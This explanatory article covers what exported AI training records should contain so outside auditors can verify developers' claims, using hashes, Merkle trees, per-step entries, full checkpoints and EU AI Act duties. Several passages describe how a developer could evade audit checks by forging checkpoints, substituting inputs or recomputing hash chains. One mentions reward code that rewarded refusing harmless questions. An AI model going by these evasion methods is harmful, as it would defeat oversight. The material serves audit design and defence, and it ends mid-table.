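# Exported AI training records: what they should contain and how outsiders can verify them

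## Training runs, their records and the claims an auditor checks

Organisations that train large AI models keep records as they go: settings, logs, lists of training data and saved copies of the unfinished model. An exported training record is the copy of this material that the organisation sends outside its systems, or opens to outsiders, for an audit. The developer that trained the model produces the record, and an outside auditor uses it to check the developer's claims about the training. A regulator, an insurer, a customer or the public then relies on the auditor's finding, usually without seeing the record. Legislatures have begun to provide for such audits, including California's in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

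Outsiders want training records because a finished model reveals little about how it was trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models. Some of the claims an auditor checks concern training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) argues that auditors can aim their tests better if they know what a model learned from. Several methods for verifying training data have been proposed, including one in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). Other claims concern safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, or computing power, where an unexplained surplus may indicate undisclosed training. Records also help investigators after something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in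 Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model gave the advice and who approved it, but at many firms those facts are scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

### How a training run works

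A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects the units after it. A model often has billions of weights. They usually start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating one operation, the optimizer step, thousands or millions of times.

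Each step begins with a batch, a set of passages from the training data in the form of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts every token in the batch from the ones before it, and the software condenses the errors into one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Finally the optimizer, the rule for updating, shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version

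wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the gradient on the next batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Large models mostly need a more elaborate rule. AdamW, a common choice, replaces gₜ with a running average of past gradients, divided by a running estimate of their typical size. These running figures make up the optimizer state. Because of them, the update at step 5,000 depends on gradients from many earlier steps as well as on the current weights and batch.

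The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, chiefly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A weights-only checkpoint is enough to use or test the model as it stood at that point. A full checkpoint holds everything needed to continue training exactly as if it had not stopped: the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generators and the place in the training data. Recording that place takes more than one number. In *OPEN-1B*, a report on a small language model built for public audit, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) save the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that picks the next source, and the leftover text not yet placed in a batch.

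An outsider can do more with a released training run if the release includes the optimizer state. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), outside researchers started from a released checkpoint, including the optimizer state, of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran the next stage of training with the institute's own configuration, changing the data paths and some housekeeping settings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) matched its models' starting weights exactly to those of released runs and confirmed the order of the data for one of them, but it could not compare the optimizer states because nobody had released them.

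Developers train models in stages. Pretraining on a huge and varied body of text uses most of the computing power and produces a base model. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically a shorter one on more specialised data such as code and mathematics. Post-training prepares the model for use through fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

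For an audit, a training run is one continuous process of adjusting a model's weights, including any restarts, from a stated starting point to a stated end. One model can involve many such runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timetable for Olmo 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute. Training took about 56 days: about 47 for pretraining, midtraining and a stage on long documents, including crash recoveries, and 9 for post-training. Midtraining consisted of two parallel runs, followed by a merging of models. For fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates side by side. After the release, it continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as a new version. Some of these runs did not contribute to a released model, so a claim about "the training" of such a model is vague unless it specifies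 which runs it covers.

Every run leaves behind the version of the code, the settings, the list of data files, a log of the loss and other measurements at each step, the checkpoints, and the cluster's records of which machines were busy. These records need interpretation even when everyone is honest. A run that restarts from an earlier checkpoint repeats some steps, so the log has two entries for each repeated step. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues drew one of the curves in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) from 26 segments of a single training campaign, and kept the newest segment's value wherever two overlapped. In another case they reloaded a run at step 17,000, changed one coefficient in the loss and continued training, which left two histories with the same first 17,000 steps. They also warn that the status "crashed" in their tracking system can mean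 that somebody stopped a short test run on purpose. A logged step may not have changed the model, because recent Olmo models, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), use an optimizer that skips any step with an abnormally large gradient.

Nobody can count on rebuilding these traces later. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that small numerical variations make two runs of the same procedure produce different weights, and that the record kept during training is therefore the only authoritative account of how a model arose. This holds for ordinary training, but Donaghy and colleagues designed OPEN-1B to be an exception, with some loss of speed.

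The running example is a fictional developer that trains a model with 7 billion parameters for 10,000 steps and saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, the interval Donaghy and colleagues chose for OPEN-1B. A real run for a model of that size is much longer. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) puts the last pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 at step 1,413,814. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 has public checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens. At about 4 million tokens per batch, that is roughly one checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

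### Four questions about a record

An auditor who receives a record needs to establish who made it, whether it has stayed unchanged since a given moment (integrity), whether it describes what happened (truthfulness), and whether it includes everything within the agreed scope (completeness). The auditor has to check each of these separately, because establishing one does not establish the others.

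Suppose the developer claims that no private medical messages went into the model and offers the data manifest, a list of every file that the run read, as evidence. The auditor establishes that the engineer in charge of the run wrote the manifest. But a week after the run, a manager deleted the line for a file of medical messages, so the manifest lacks integrity even though its author is known.

A manifest that nobody has changed since the engineer saved it can still be false. If the engineer listed the medical file under the name of a public encyclopedia, the auditor receives that false entry intact. This can also happen without bad faith, for example when a script logs the files scheduled for training but the software reads different ones.

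In a third version, every line is true and the run read only the listed files, but the developer then fine-tuned the model on the medical messages in a second run and exported nothing about it. The record is incomplete if the agreed scope was all training that led to the released model. If the scope was only the first run, the record is complete but does not support the claim about the model. The auditor therefore has to compare the scope with the claim before opening any files.

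An auditor needs to answer the first two questions as well as test whether entries are true. An entry's truth can be tested without knowing who has edited it. But if the developer can still alter the record after learning which entries the auditor will test, it can correct those entries, and their passing is then little evidence that the rest are true.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Cryptography offers several tools for the first two questions, and all those described below use hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who recorded a checkpoint's hash in March can therefore check in June whether a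 file is the same checkpoint, without having kept a copy. The hash identifies only the file, and as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, an auditor can't learn from it how the file was produced.

A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), the signed statements cover data, code, software environment, settings and hardware. They also include the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach them to a different model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform on which an outside verifier checks signatures and hashes recorded during training. A signature shows that the developer signed the file, as long as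 the key really belongs to the developer and nobody has stolen it. The developer can still sign a different version later.

An auditor wants to fix all of a record's entries in place at once. Four log entries from the example run, e₁ to e₄, describe the checkpoints at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400. Each holds the step number, the documents in the batches since the previous entry, the loss and the hash of the checkpoint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger much like this. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

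| Entry | Hash chain | Merkle tree, bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ (step 100) | c₁ = H(e₁) | a₁ = H(e₁) |
| e₂ (step 200) | c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ e₂) | a₂ = H(e₂) |
| e₃ (step 300) | c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ e₃) | a₃ = H(e₃) |
| e₄ (step 400) | c₄ = H(c₃ ‖ e₄) | a₄ = H(e₄) |

Each value in the hash chain is computed partly from the one before. If somebody changes e₂, then c₂ changes, and so do c₃ and c₄. Deleting an entry or swapping two also changes the final value, so an auditor who holds a genuine copy of c₄ can detect any change to the four entries. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents an evidence log built on such a chain, acknowledges that whoever controls the storage could alter an entry and recompute the entire chain. The new chain would be internally consistent, so an auditor could detect the change only by comparing its final value with a copy of the original c₄ held by somebody else.

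A Merkle tree combines the same hashes in pairs. The first pair gives b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), the second gives b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄), and these two together give the root, r = H(b₁ ‖ b₂). Like c₄, the root fixes all four entries, but it also allows a short proof about one of them. To show that e₃ belongs to the record, the developer gives the auditor e₃, a₄ and b₁. The auditor computes a₃ from e₃, b₂ from a₃ and a₄, and the root from b₁ and b₂, then compares the result with r. The other three entries can stay private. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a record with a million entries needs about 20. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific model training, uses one root for all the checkpoints of an epoch, a full pass through the data. For logs that keep growing, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends Merkle-tree proofs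 that expose any later deletion or modification.

When the developer publishes r, or gives it to someone outside its control, r becomes a commitment that binds the developer to the four entries without revealing them. A checkpoint of many gigabytes is impossible to guess, but an outsider could discover a short entry, such as a learning rate, by hashing every plausible value until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the entry before hashing and to disclose that number only when opening the commitment.

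None of this addresses the third question, and it addresses only part of the fourth. A chain or tree reveals that an entry was removed, but not that an entry was never written. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the auditor recomputes the commitment to the data, recomputes the chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and looks for contradictions among the recorded measurements. A developer that invented consistent lists of documents before building the chain would pass all four checks. Donaghy and colleagues reduce the whole OPEN-1B run to a single hash. By itself, the hash only shows whether the declaration has been changed, although they write that it definitively proves that the model was trained as declared. The evidence that the declaration is true comes from people who re-run individual steps and get the same values.

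## Deciding what the record must contain

If a developer never saved the inputs to a training step, nobody can re-run that step later. The developer therefore has to decide what to save before training starts, and the best guide is the claim that the record will have to support. Suppose the fictional developer of the 7-billion-parameter model claims that its run took about 1.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the computing power used in training is

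C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model processes. With batches of 4 million tokens, 10,000 steps come to 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens, and 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) gives the developer's figure. To check it, an auditor needs the number of weights from the run specification, the size of each batch from the per-step entries, and a list of every step that the machines ran. The list is easy to forget. If the engineers tried another learning rate for 3,000 steps and then went back, the true figure is 30 per cent higher, even though the released model owes nothing to those steps. The cluster's own records allow a second estimate. At a sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one chip would need about 1,170 hours for the claimed work, so a cluster log showing 3,000 chip-hours would call for an explanation.

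To check the claim that no private medical messages went into the model, an auditor needs the data manifest, something that ties each batch to the manifest, and the same two things for every later round of fine-tuning. To check a claim about safety training, the auditor needs the example answers, the reward code, and the test results from before and after the training. Developers can't foresee every claim. An accident may raise a question nobody thought of during training, and by then it is too late to save anything more. A record for general use therefore has to contain more than any one claim requires.

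| Part of the record | Question for the auditor | What the auditor cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run specification: model design, settings, starting weights | What did the developer set out to run? | Whether a step followed the stated settings and began from the stated model |
| Data manifest: hashes, sources, filtering and order | What did the model train on, and in what sequence? | Whether a document was in a batch, and whether a filter removed what it should have |
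| Code and software environment | Which program turned data into updates? | Whether the code matches the specification; any re-run of a step |
| Per-step entries | What happened at each step? | Which batch led to which update |
| Full checkpoints | What state was the run in? | Whether the recorded steps lead from one saved state to the next |
| Restarts, rollbacks and abandoned branches | Which steps led to the released model? | Total computing power; whether the developer picked the best of several attempts |
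| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: environments, reward code, graders, sampled outputs | Which behaviour did the developer reward? | Claims about safety training; any update based on the model's own outputs |
| Evaluations during training | What did the developer know about the model, and when? | Whether a test came before the decision that relied on it |
| Approvals and waivers | Who decided, and on what conditions? | Whether anyone authorised a data source, an exception or a release |
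| Computing power used | How much work did the machines do? | Whether the recorded steps account for all of that work |

The manifest needs file names and, for each part of the data, the details that Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording: its source, how the developer collected it, its licence, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the version used in training. An auditor checking whether a filter worked also needs the files it removed, or at least their hashes. The manifest should also record the order of the data, because the same documents in a different order produce different weights.

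### What each step's entry must tie together

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give an exact list of fields for a per-step entry. Their system is for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check the work. It uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Each entry has up to ten fields:

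- the version of the record format
- a fingerprint of the run specification
- the step number
- a hash of the run's state before the step
- a hash of the state after it
- the position of the batch, with a proof that the batch belongs to the agreed dataset
- a link to the previous entry
- flags that mark checkpoints and the last step
- a hash of the final weights, in the last entry only
- the reported loss, learning rate and size of the weight update

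The provider writes the measurements in the last field, so they too are only claims until somebody recomputes them. The hashes let an auditor do that with the right inputs.

Xia and colleagues removed the links one at a time to find out what each contributes. Without the fingerprint of the specification, a provider could swap the base model and still pass the check. Without the link to the batch, it could train on data from outside the agreed dataset. Without the link to the checkpoint, it could forge the checkpoint for the last block of steps, presumably because no later step starts from it. In each case, the auditor reruns the step on the provider's inputs and gets the recorded result, but cannot tell that these were not the agreed inputs. More generally, if an entry does not fix one of the inputs to a step, the provider can substitute that input afterwards.

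These tests used simulated attacks and a small checker built around a two-layer model, so they are not evidence about live training of a large model. This limitation matters less than it would for a detection rate, because the gap follows from the design of the record and would exist at any scale. Even with complete links, the checks rejected nothing when the simulated provider poisoned the training data but listed the poisoned data properly.

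Another small test bears on how many entries to keep. Xia and colleagues fabricated the update at step 7 of a 20-step run that had a checkpoint every 5 steps, then checked steps 8 and 10. Later steps can still be computed correctly from a corrupted state. An earlier version of their checker, which did not require the steps between the checkpoint and the step being checked, accepted forged evidence for both. The newer version, which requires every entry from the preceding checkpoint onwards and re-runs them all, rejected both. That check could not be run if a developer logged only every tenth step to save space.

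### Full and weights-only checkpoints

A developer may be tempted to export a series of weights-only checkpoints and leave it at that. An auditor could test each one and see roughly when an ability appeared, but could not check the steps in between. The full update rule of AdamW, the optimizer introduced earlier, shows why:

mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ₊₁ = β₂vₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ(m̂ₜ₊₁ / (√v̂ₜ₊₁ + ε) + λwₜ)

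Here m and v are the optimizer's moments, the running averages of the gradient and of its square. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how slowly the averages change, ε prevents division by zero, and λ pulls the weights gently towards zero. The hats mark division by 1 − β₁ᵗ⁺¹ for m and 1 − β₂ᵗ⁺¹ for v, which corrects for both averages starting at zero and matters only early in a run.

Suppose a single weight at step 5,000 has m = 0.02 and v = 0.0004, and its next gradient is −0.01. If β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.95, m becomes 0.017 and v becomes 0.000385. Ignoring ε and λ, the fraction m/√v is about 0.87, so the weight falls by 0.87η. An auditor who has only the weights must start both averages from zero. After the correction for a first step, m̂ is −0.01 and v̂ is 0.0001, so the fraction is −1 and the weight rises by η, even though the auditor used the same weights, batch and code as the developer.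 A mismatch in this test is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, because an honest developer would produce one too.

An auditor needs the position in the schedule because the learning rate ηₜ changes during a run. A common schedule lowers the rate from its peak to zero along a cosine curve. Halfway through, the rate is half the peak, so an auditor who restarted the schedule there would take steps twice as large as the developer did. In designs that switch off random units during each step, the state of the random-number generator determines which ones. It often also determines how the software shuffles the data. Without the data position, the auditor does not know which batch comes next.

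ReplayAudit uses full checkpoints, including the optimizer's step counters and the scheduler's state. Xia and colleagues warn that saving less than the full state can change the course of training even when the weights look plausible. They made doctored copies of an honest run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one they changed only the optimizer's first moments, and in another only the data position. They recomputed the hashes in both so that each record was internally consistent, but their checks still rejected both copies. Weights-only checkpoints would have contained no moments or data positions to compare. They also list manipulating the random numbers as a possible attack, but they did not simulate it.

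Many runs also keep a more precise copy of the weights than the one they publish. The optimizer updates the precise copy, so rounding it for export destroys the exact state. Some optimizers, such as the one used for recent Olmo models, skip abnormally large gradients. They use recent training history to identify these gradients, so the checkpoint should include that history too.

### Restarts, branches and reinforcement learning

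When a run restarts from an earlier checkpoint, an audit record needs both sets of entries for the repeated steps, labelled to tell them apart. Keeping only the newer values, as Tao and colleagues did for a graph, would hide some of the computation. For each continuous stretch of training, the record should include an identifier, the hash of the starting checkpoint, any settings that changed, and why the stretch began and ended. An auditor can use these to draw the run as a tree and trace the released model back to its starting weights. An abandoned branch needs the same entries as a successful one. Otherwise a developer that ran five variants and kept the one with the best safety score could present it as the only attempt.

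A reinforcement learning record needs to contain more than a pretraining record because the model generates its own training data. In pretraining, the manifest and the data position identify the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update depends on both the answers and the scores. An auditor who wants to repeat an update needs the sampled outputs, the version of the environment (the task and the tools the model could use), the reward code, and the exact version and instructions of any model that acted as a grader. Common methods also compare each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that generated it, so the record should contain that earlier probability.

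Reward code also matters to an auditor who never re-runs a step. A developer may say it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, while the code gave the full reward to any refusal, including of harmless questions. Where people supplied the feedback, Ojewale and colleagues would record how the developer gathered it, the resulting sets of preferences, the reward models built from them, and the later training runs that used them.

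An evaluation score is of little use to an auditor unless the record also includes the checkpoint, the versions of the test and script, the date, and the limitations known at the time. Dates let the auditor tell whether the developer tested for a dangerous ability before deciding to continue training or only after the release.

### Joining technical events to decisions

Tracking software already captures much of the technical material, but rarely who allowed what. Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that puts both in one chronological sequence. Small pieces of software called emitters, placed in the training code, the deployment tools and the live service, record events such as the start of a fine-tuning run, the completion of a checkpoint or a change to a setting. People add three other kinds of event. An approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A risk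 waiver permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that the licences are in order. Each of these three includes the name of the person responsible, the reasons, the items covered, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

The record is useful because it keeps everything in one place. Suppose a manager at the fictional developer signs a waiver in March that allows a dataset with an unclear licence to be used only for an internal research model. In May, an engineer starts training the public model on the same dataset. The training log shows only that the dataset was used, and the waiver on its own looks like proper procedure. An auditor who reads the two events in sequence, with the same dataset identifier in both, can see that the waiver did not cover the May run.

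All events share the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, the hashes that chain the entries together, and an optional signature. Particular industries can use profiles to add requirements, such as an approval before any deployment. The event log is append-only, which means the software adds entries but does not change old ones. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small Python library to show that the idea is practical. It attaches to Hugging Face's widely used training program with a few lines of code, and people enter their decisions through a command-line tool.

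The design needs additions for auditing a training run. The core fields identify a model but not a run, although one model can come from many runs. The library records the start and end of fine-tuning, the end of each epoch, evaluations and saved checkpoints. Pretraining often makes only about one pass through the data, so the epoch events would add almost nothing between the start and the end. The trail works better if it holds decisions and pointers, with the per-step entries in a separate log. Ojewale and colleagues note that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, and that a busy system can produce millions of records, which nobody can read without tools to search and summarise them.

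It is harder to say how far ordinary practice falls short. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source projects that use software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They found 2,937 lines of code that write to a log and classified a sample of 340 by hand. Of these, 249 (73.2 per cent) recorded only debugging messages and other general information, with no metrics. Another 48 recorded settings such as the learning rate, 17 recorded performance, 15 recorded weights, and 11 had an unclear purpose. No category covered fairness or privacy measures, even though the projects used libraries that compute them.

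The 73.2 per cent is a share of lines of code, so it is a poor guide to what the logs contain. One line inside a training loop may write 10,000 entries, while a debugging line may write only one. Foalem and colleagues also excluded the command that opens a session in Weights & Biases, a popular tracking tool, though a project can record all its settings through that command.

Their account of what auditors need is weaker, since no auditors took part. They derived a list of metrics from the documentation of 361 function calls in the same libraries and added what the projects already logged. They then wrote to 2,735 contributors, of whom 22 (0.8 per cent) replied. All 22 agreed that logging performance and settings is essential for auditing, and 21 said the same of fairness, but none chose measures of individual fairness (whether a model treats similar people alike) when asked what they record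 themselves. What the auditor of a training run needs still has to be worked out from the claims and the tests they require.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 53, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date, including the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results. The provider must give the documentation to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, or to national authorities on request.

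Annex XI sets the record's minimum contents. It requires a general description of the model, which according to Prighter's *Annex XI* includes its intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The record must also cover the training methods and main design choices, the type and origin of the data and how the provider selected and cleaned it, the computing power and training time, and energy use. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these items into a model documentation form, which marks whether the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model may receive each one.

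The provider must also publish a summary of the training data, using a Commission template that covers the main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and private data, and the web domains from which the provider collected the most content. According to a note in the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the other duties but must still publish this summary. Annex IV, the corresponding list for high-risk systems, includes the training methods, the origin and labelling of the data, the computing resources, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

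These documents are all descriptions, and none of them requires a hash of every data file, per-step entries, optimizer states or a list of abandoned branches. A provider could fill in every field correctly and leave an auditor with nothing to re-run. The documents are more useful as a source of claims to check. For example, an auditor can test the computing power stated under Annex XI against the step entries and the cluster's records.

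The safer reading of Article 12 is that its logging duty covers a system's operation rather than its training. The European Commission's *Article 12* says that high-risk systems must allow automatic logging "over the lifetime of the system". Although that phrase could include training, the purposes given in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* do not. They are to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to help monitor it after it goes on the market, and to monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* connects the first purpose with experiment tracking and data versioning, since someone who investigates a fault may need to trace it back to the training data. That is sensible engineering advice, but it goes beyond what the article's wording requires. The duty concerns what the finished system can log,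 and the same guide acknowledges that the Act does not specify which data to record. Article 12 affects training mainly where a provider retrains a system that is already in use.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 12 and Annex IV, start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these two dates from August 2026 and August 2027 respectively.

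### Cost and trade secrets

A developer may object that a record on this scale costs too much and gives away trade secrets. Xia and colleagues measured the added time while fine-tuning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Hashing the full state at every step added at most 0.74 per cent to the time per step, and writing the commitments and checkpoints added at most 0.20 per cent. Software that always performs its arithmetic in the same order added much more, between 13 and 77 per cent, but a developer needs it for exact re-runs, not for keeping a log.

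However, the low figures depend on LoRA, which trains so few weights that a checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter model took only about 61 megabytes. A full checkpoint of the example model, at 12 bytes per weight, would be more than a thousand times larger, so the percentages do not apply to pretraining. The developer can save checkpoints less often, but then the auditor has to re-run more steps. Xia and colleagues estimated this trade-off for a 200-step run of the 7-billion-parameter model in which the auditor tests 10 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps instead of every 5 would cut the share of time spent writing checkpoints from 0.96 to 0.24 per cent, but raise the number of steps the auditor has to re-run from about 28 to 86.

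Secrecy is the more serious objection. In ReplayAudit, the auditor receives all the reported losses and the checkpoints and batches needed for each test, and testing one step can expose neighbouring steps. A leading developer could have to hand over its most valuable weights, data mixture and reward code. The batches may also contain personal information.

The usual answer is to keep the full record and export only part of it. The fictional developer might send the auditor the list of runs, the per-step entries, the approvals and the hashes of everything else. The checkpoints, reward code and data would stay on its own systems, where the auditor could open chosen items under supervision. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for material that cannot leave an organisation. Each pointer gives the place where an event is stored, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version,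 file hashes and a general statement about the files. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* applies a Merkle tree to the documents in a dataset for a similar purpose. EU law also gives different readers different information. The AI Office can request the full technical documentation, companies that build on a model receive a version that respects trade secrets, and the public gets the summary of training data.

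A hash does not show that a file's contents are true, so partial export works only if the auditor chooses which files to open and the developer has kept all of them, including those it did not export. The record also needs a rule for files that the developer must delete, for instance because a person has a legal right to have their data erased. The developer can keep the deleted file's hash and add an entry with the date and reason for the deletion. The auditor can no longer re-run the steps that used the file, but can still see which steps those were.

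## Choosing file formats and packaging the export

When part of a record stays on the developer's systems, the auditor has to match it to the exported part by hash and by name. To do this, the auditor must be able to read the files without the developer's software. Each entry also needs exactly one byte encoding, because different encodings of the same content produce different hashes. Runs, datasets, code and checkpoints need identifiers that nobody can reuse for something else.

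PyTorch, the most widely used training library, normally saves checkpoints in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it. Safetensors avoids that risk because it stores only arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. JSON Lines, a plain-text format with one entry per line, is enough for the step log. A large checkpoint usually comes in many pieces, often one per chip, so the export also needs a list of which piece holds which part of the model.

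JSON allows the same entry to be written as different bytes. Any program will read `{"step":4300,"loss":2.50}` and `{"loss":2.5,"step":4300}` as the same data, but their hashes are unrelated. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes this by sorting the field names, dropping optional spaces and writing each number in only one way. It treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, so whole numbers above 2⁵³ can lose digits. A developer should therefore write a long random seed as text.

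It is better to hash the exact stored bytes and deal with numerical differences when comparing re-runs than to round the weights first. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* rounds every weight to eight decimal places before hashing to remove small numerical differences, but this does not make the hash stable. Suppose a re-run of the 7-billion-parameter model shifts each weight by 10⁻¹⁰. The rounded values lie 10⁻⁸ apart, so about one weight in a hundred rounds to a different value. That is about 70 million changed weights, and a single one is enough to change the hash.

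The best identifier for a file is its own hash. A run has nothing to hash when it starts, so the software should give it a long random identifier at launch. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* commits to a list of document IDs. If those IDs are only names, the developer could replace a document's text and the commitment would still match. Using hashes of the text as IDs would make that change detectable.

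### A specimen entry and manifest

The entry below is for step 4,300 of the example run. The run crashed after step 4,260 and restarted from the checkpoint at step 4,200. The table shortens the hashes, which have 64 characters in the file.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| format | step-entry/1 | Version of the published field definitions |
| run | 6f1c0e52-… | Random identifier from the launch of the run |
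| segment | 2 | Second continuous stretch, after the restart |
| sequence | 4360 | Place in the log, 60 ahead of the step number because 60 steps ran twice |
| step | 4300 | The update that turned state 4,299 into state 4,300 |
| specification | sha256:9b1e… | Hash of the run specification |
| state_before | sha256:c07a… | Hash of the full state before the update |
| state_after | sha256:51d8… | Hash of the full state after it |
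| batch | sha256:e3f4… | Merkle root of the ordered list of documents |
| tokens | 4000000 | Tokens in the batch |
| loss | "2.3174" | Nats per token, averaged over the batch before the update |
| learning_rate | "0.00018272" | Rate used in this update |
| time | 2026-03-14T09:26:53Z | End of the step, in universal time |
| checkpoint | sha256:77b2… | Hash of the checkpoint's list of files |
| previous | sha256:0d95… | Hash of entry 4,359 |

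The batch field holds a root because the full list of document hashes would be too long. At about 1,000 tokens per document, a batch has 4,000 documents, and their hashes take up 128 kilobytes. The lists for the whole run come to about 1.3 gigabytes and belong in a separate file. The auditor can easily check the restart by confirming that state_before in the first entry of segment 2 matches the state saved at step 4,200.

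Most steps have no checkpoint, so the checkpoint field in their entries should contain "not applicable" rather than be left blank. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners on listing software components, recommends stating whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. Training records should do the same.

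The top-level manifest describes the whole package, and an auditor would normally open it first.

| Field | Content for the example |
|---|---|
| Format | export-manifest/1, canonical JSON, SHA-256 |
| Scope | All training from the random starting weights to the released model, version 1.0 |
| Runs | One pretraining run with 2 segments and 10,060 entries; its identifier and the hash of its last entry |
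| Files | Path, size and hash of each file, and whether the developer exported, kept or deleted it |
| Datasets | Identifier, Merkle root and licence of each, and the tokens used from it |
| Code | Hashes of the source code and of the packaged software environment |
| Released model | Hash of the published weights, the checkpoint they came from and the conversion script |
| Redactions | Number of withheld fields and the hash of the list that explains them |
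| Known gaps | Anything the developer failed to record, with the steps affected |
| Origin | Who compiled the manifest, when, with which tool and from which logs |
| Signature | The developer's signature, in a separate file |

Without the conversion script, an auditor could not connect the released file, with its rounded weights, to the run.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) binds data sources, preprocessing, licences and per-epoch quota counters to a manifest. A simpler check is to add up the token counts for each dataset. In the example, the total must be 40.24 billion, because the machines processed 240 million tokens a second time after the crash. If the total is exactly 40 billion, the manifest has left out the repeated steps.

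The origin field corresponds to CISA's "generation context", the stage at which someone compiled the list. A manifest built from logs the software wrote during training is better evidence than one an engineer pieced together months later, even if both look the same.

### What existing formats can express

None of the common formats has standard fields for the history of individual training steps. Several cover other parts of the record, and a developer can combine them.

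| Format | Made for | What it can express about training | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3 | Inventories of software, models and datasets | Settings, a description of the training, links between a model and its data | Settings that change during a run; steps |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | The same | A model card, datasets, parent models, workflows | Standard names for most training settings; steps |
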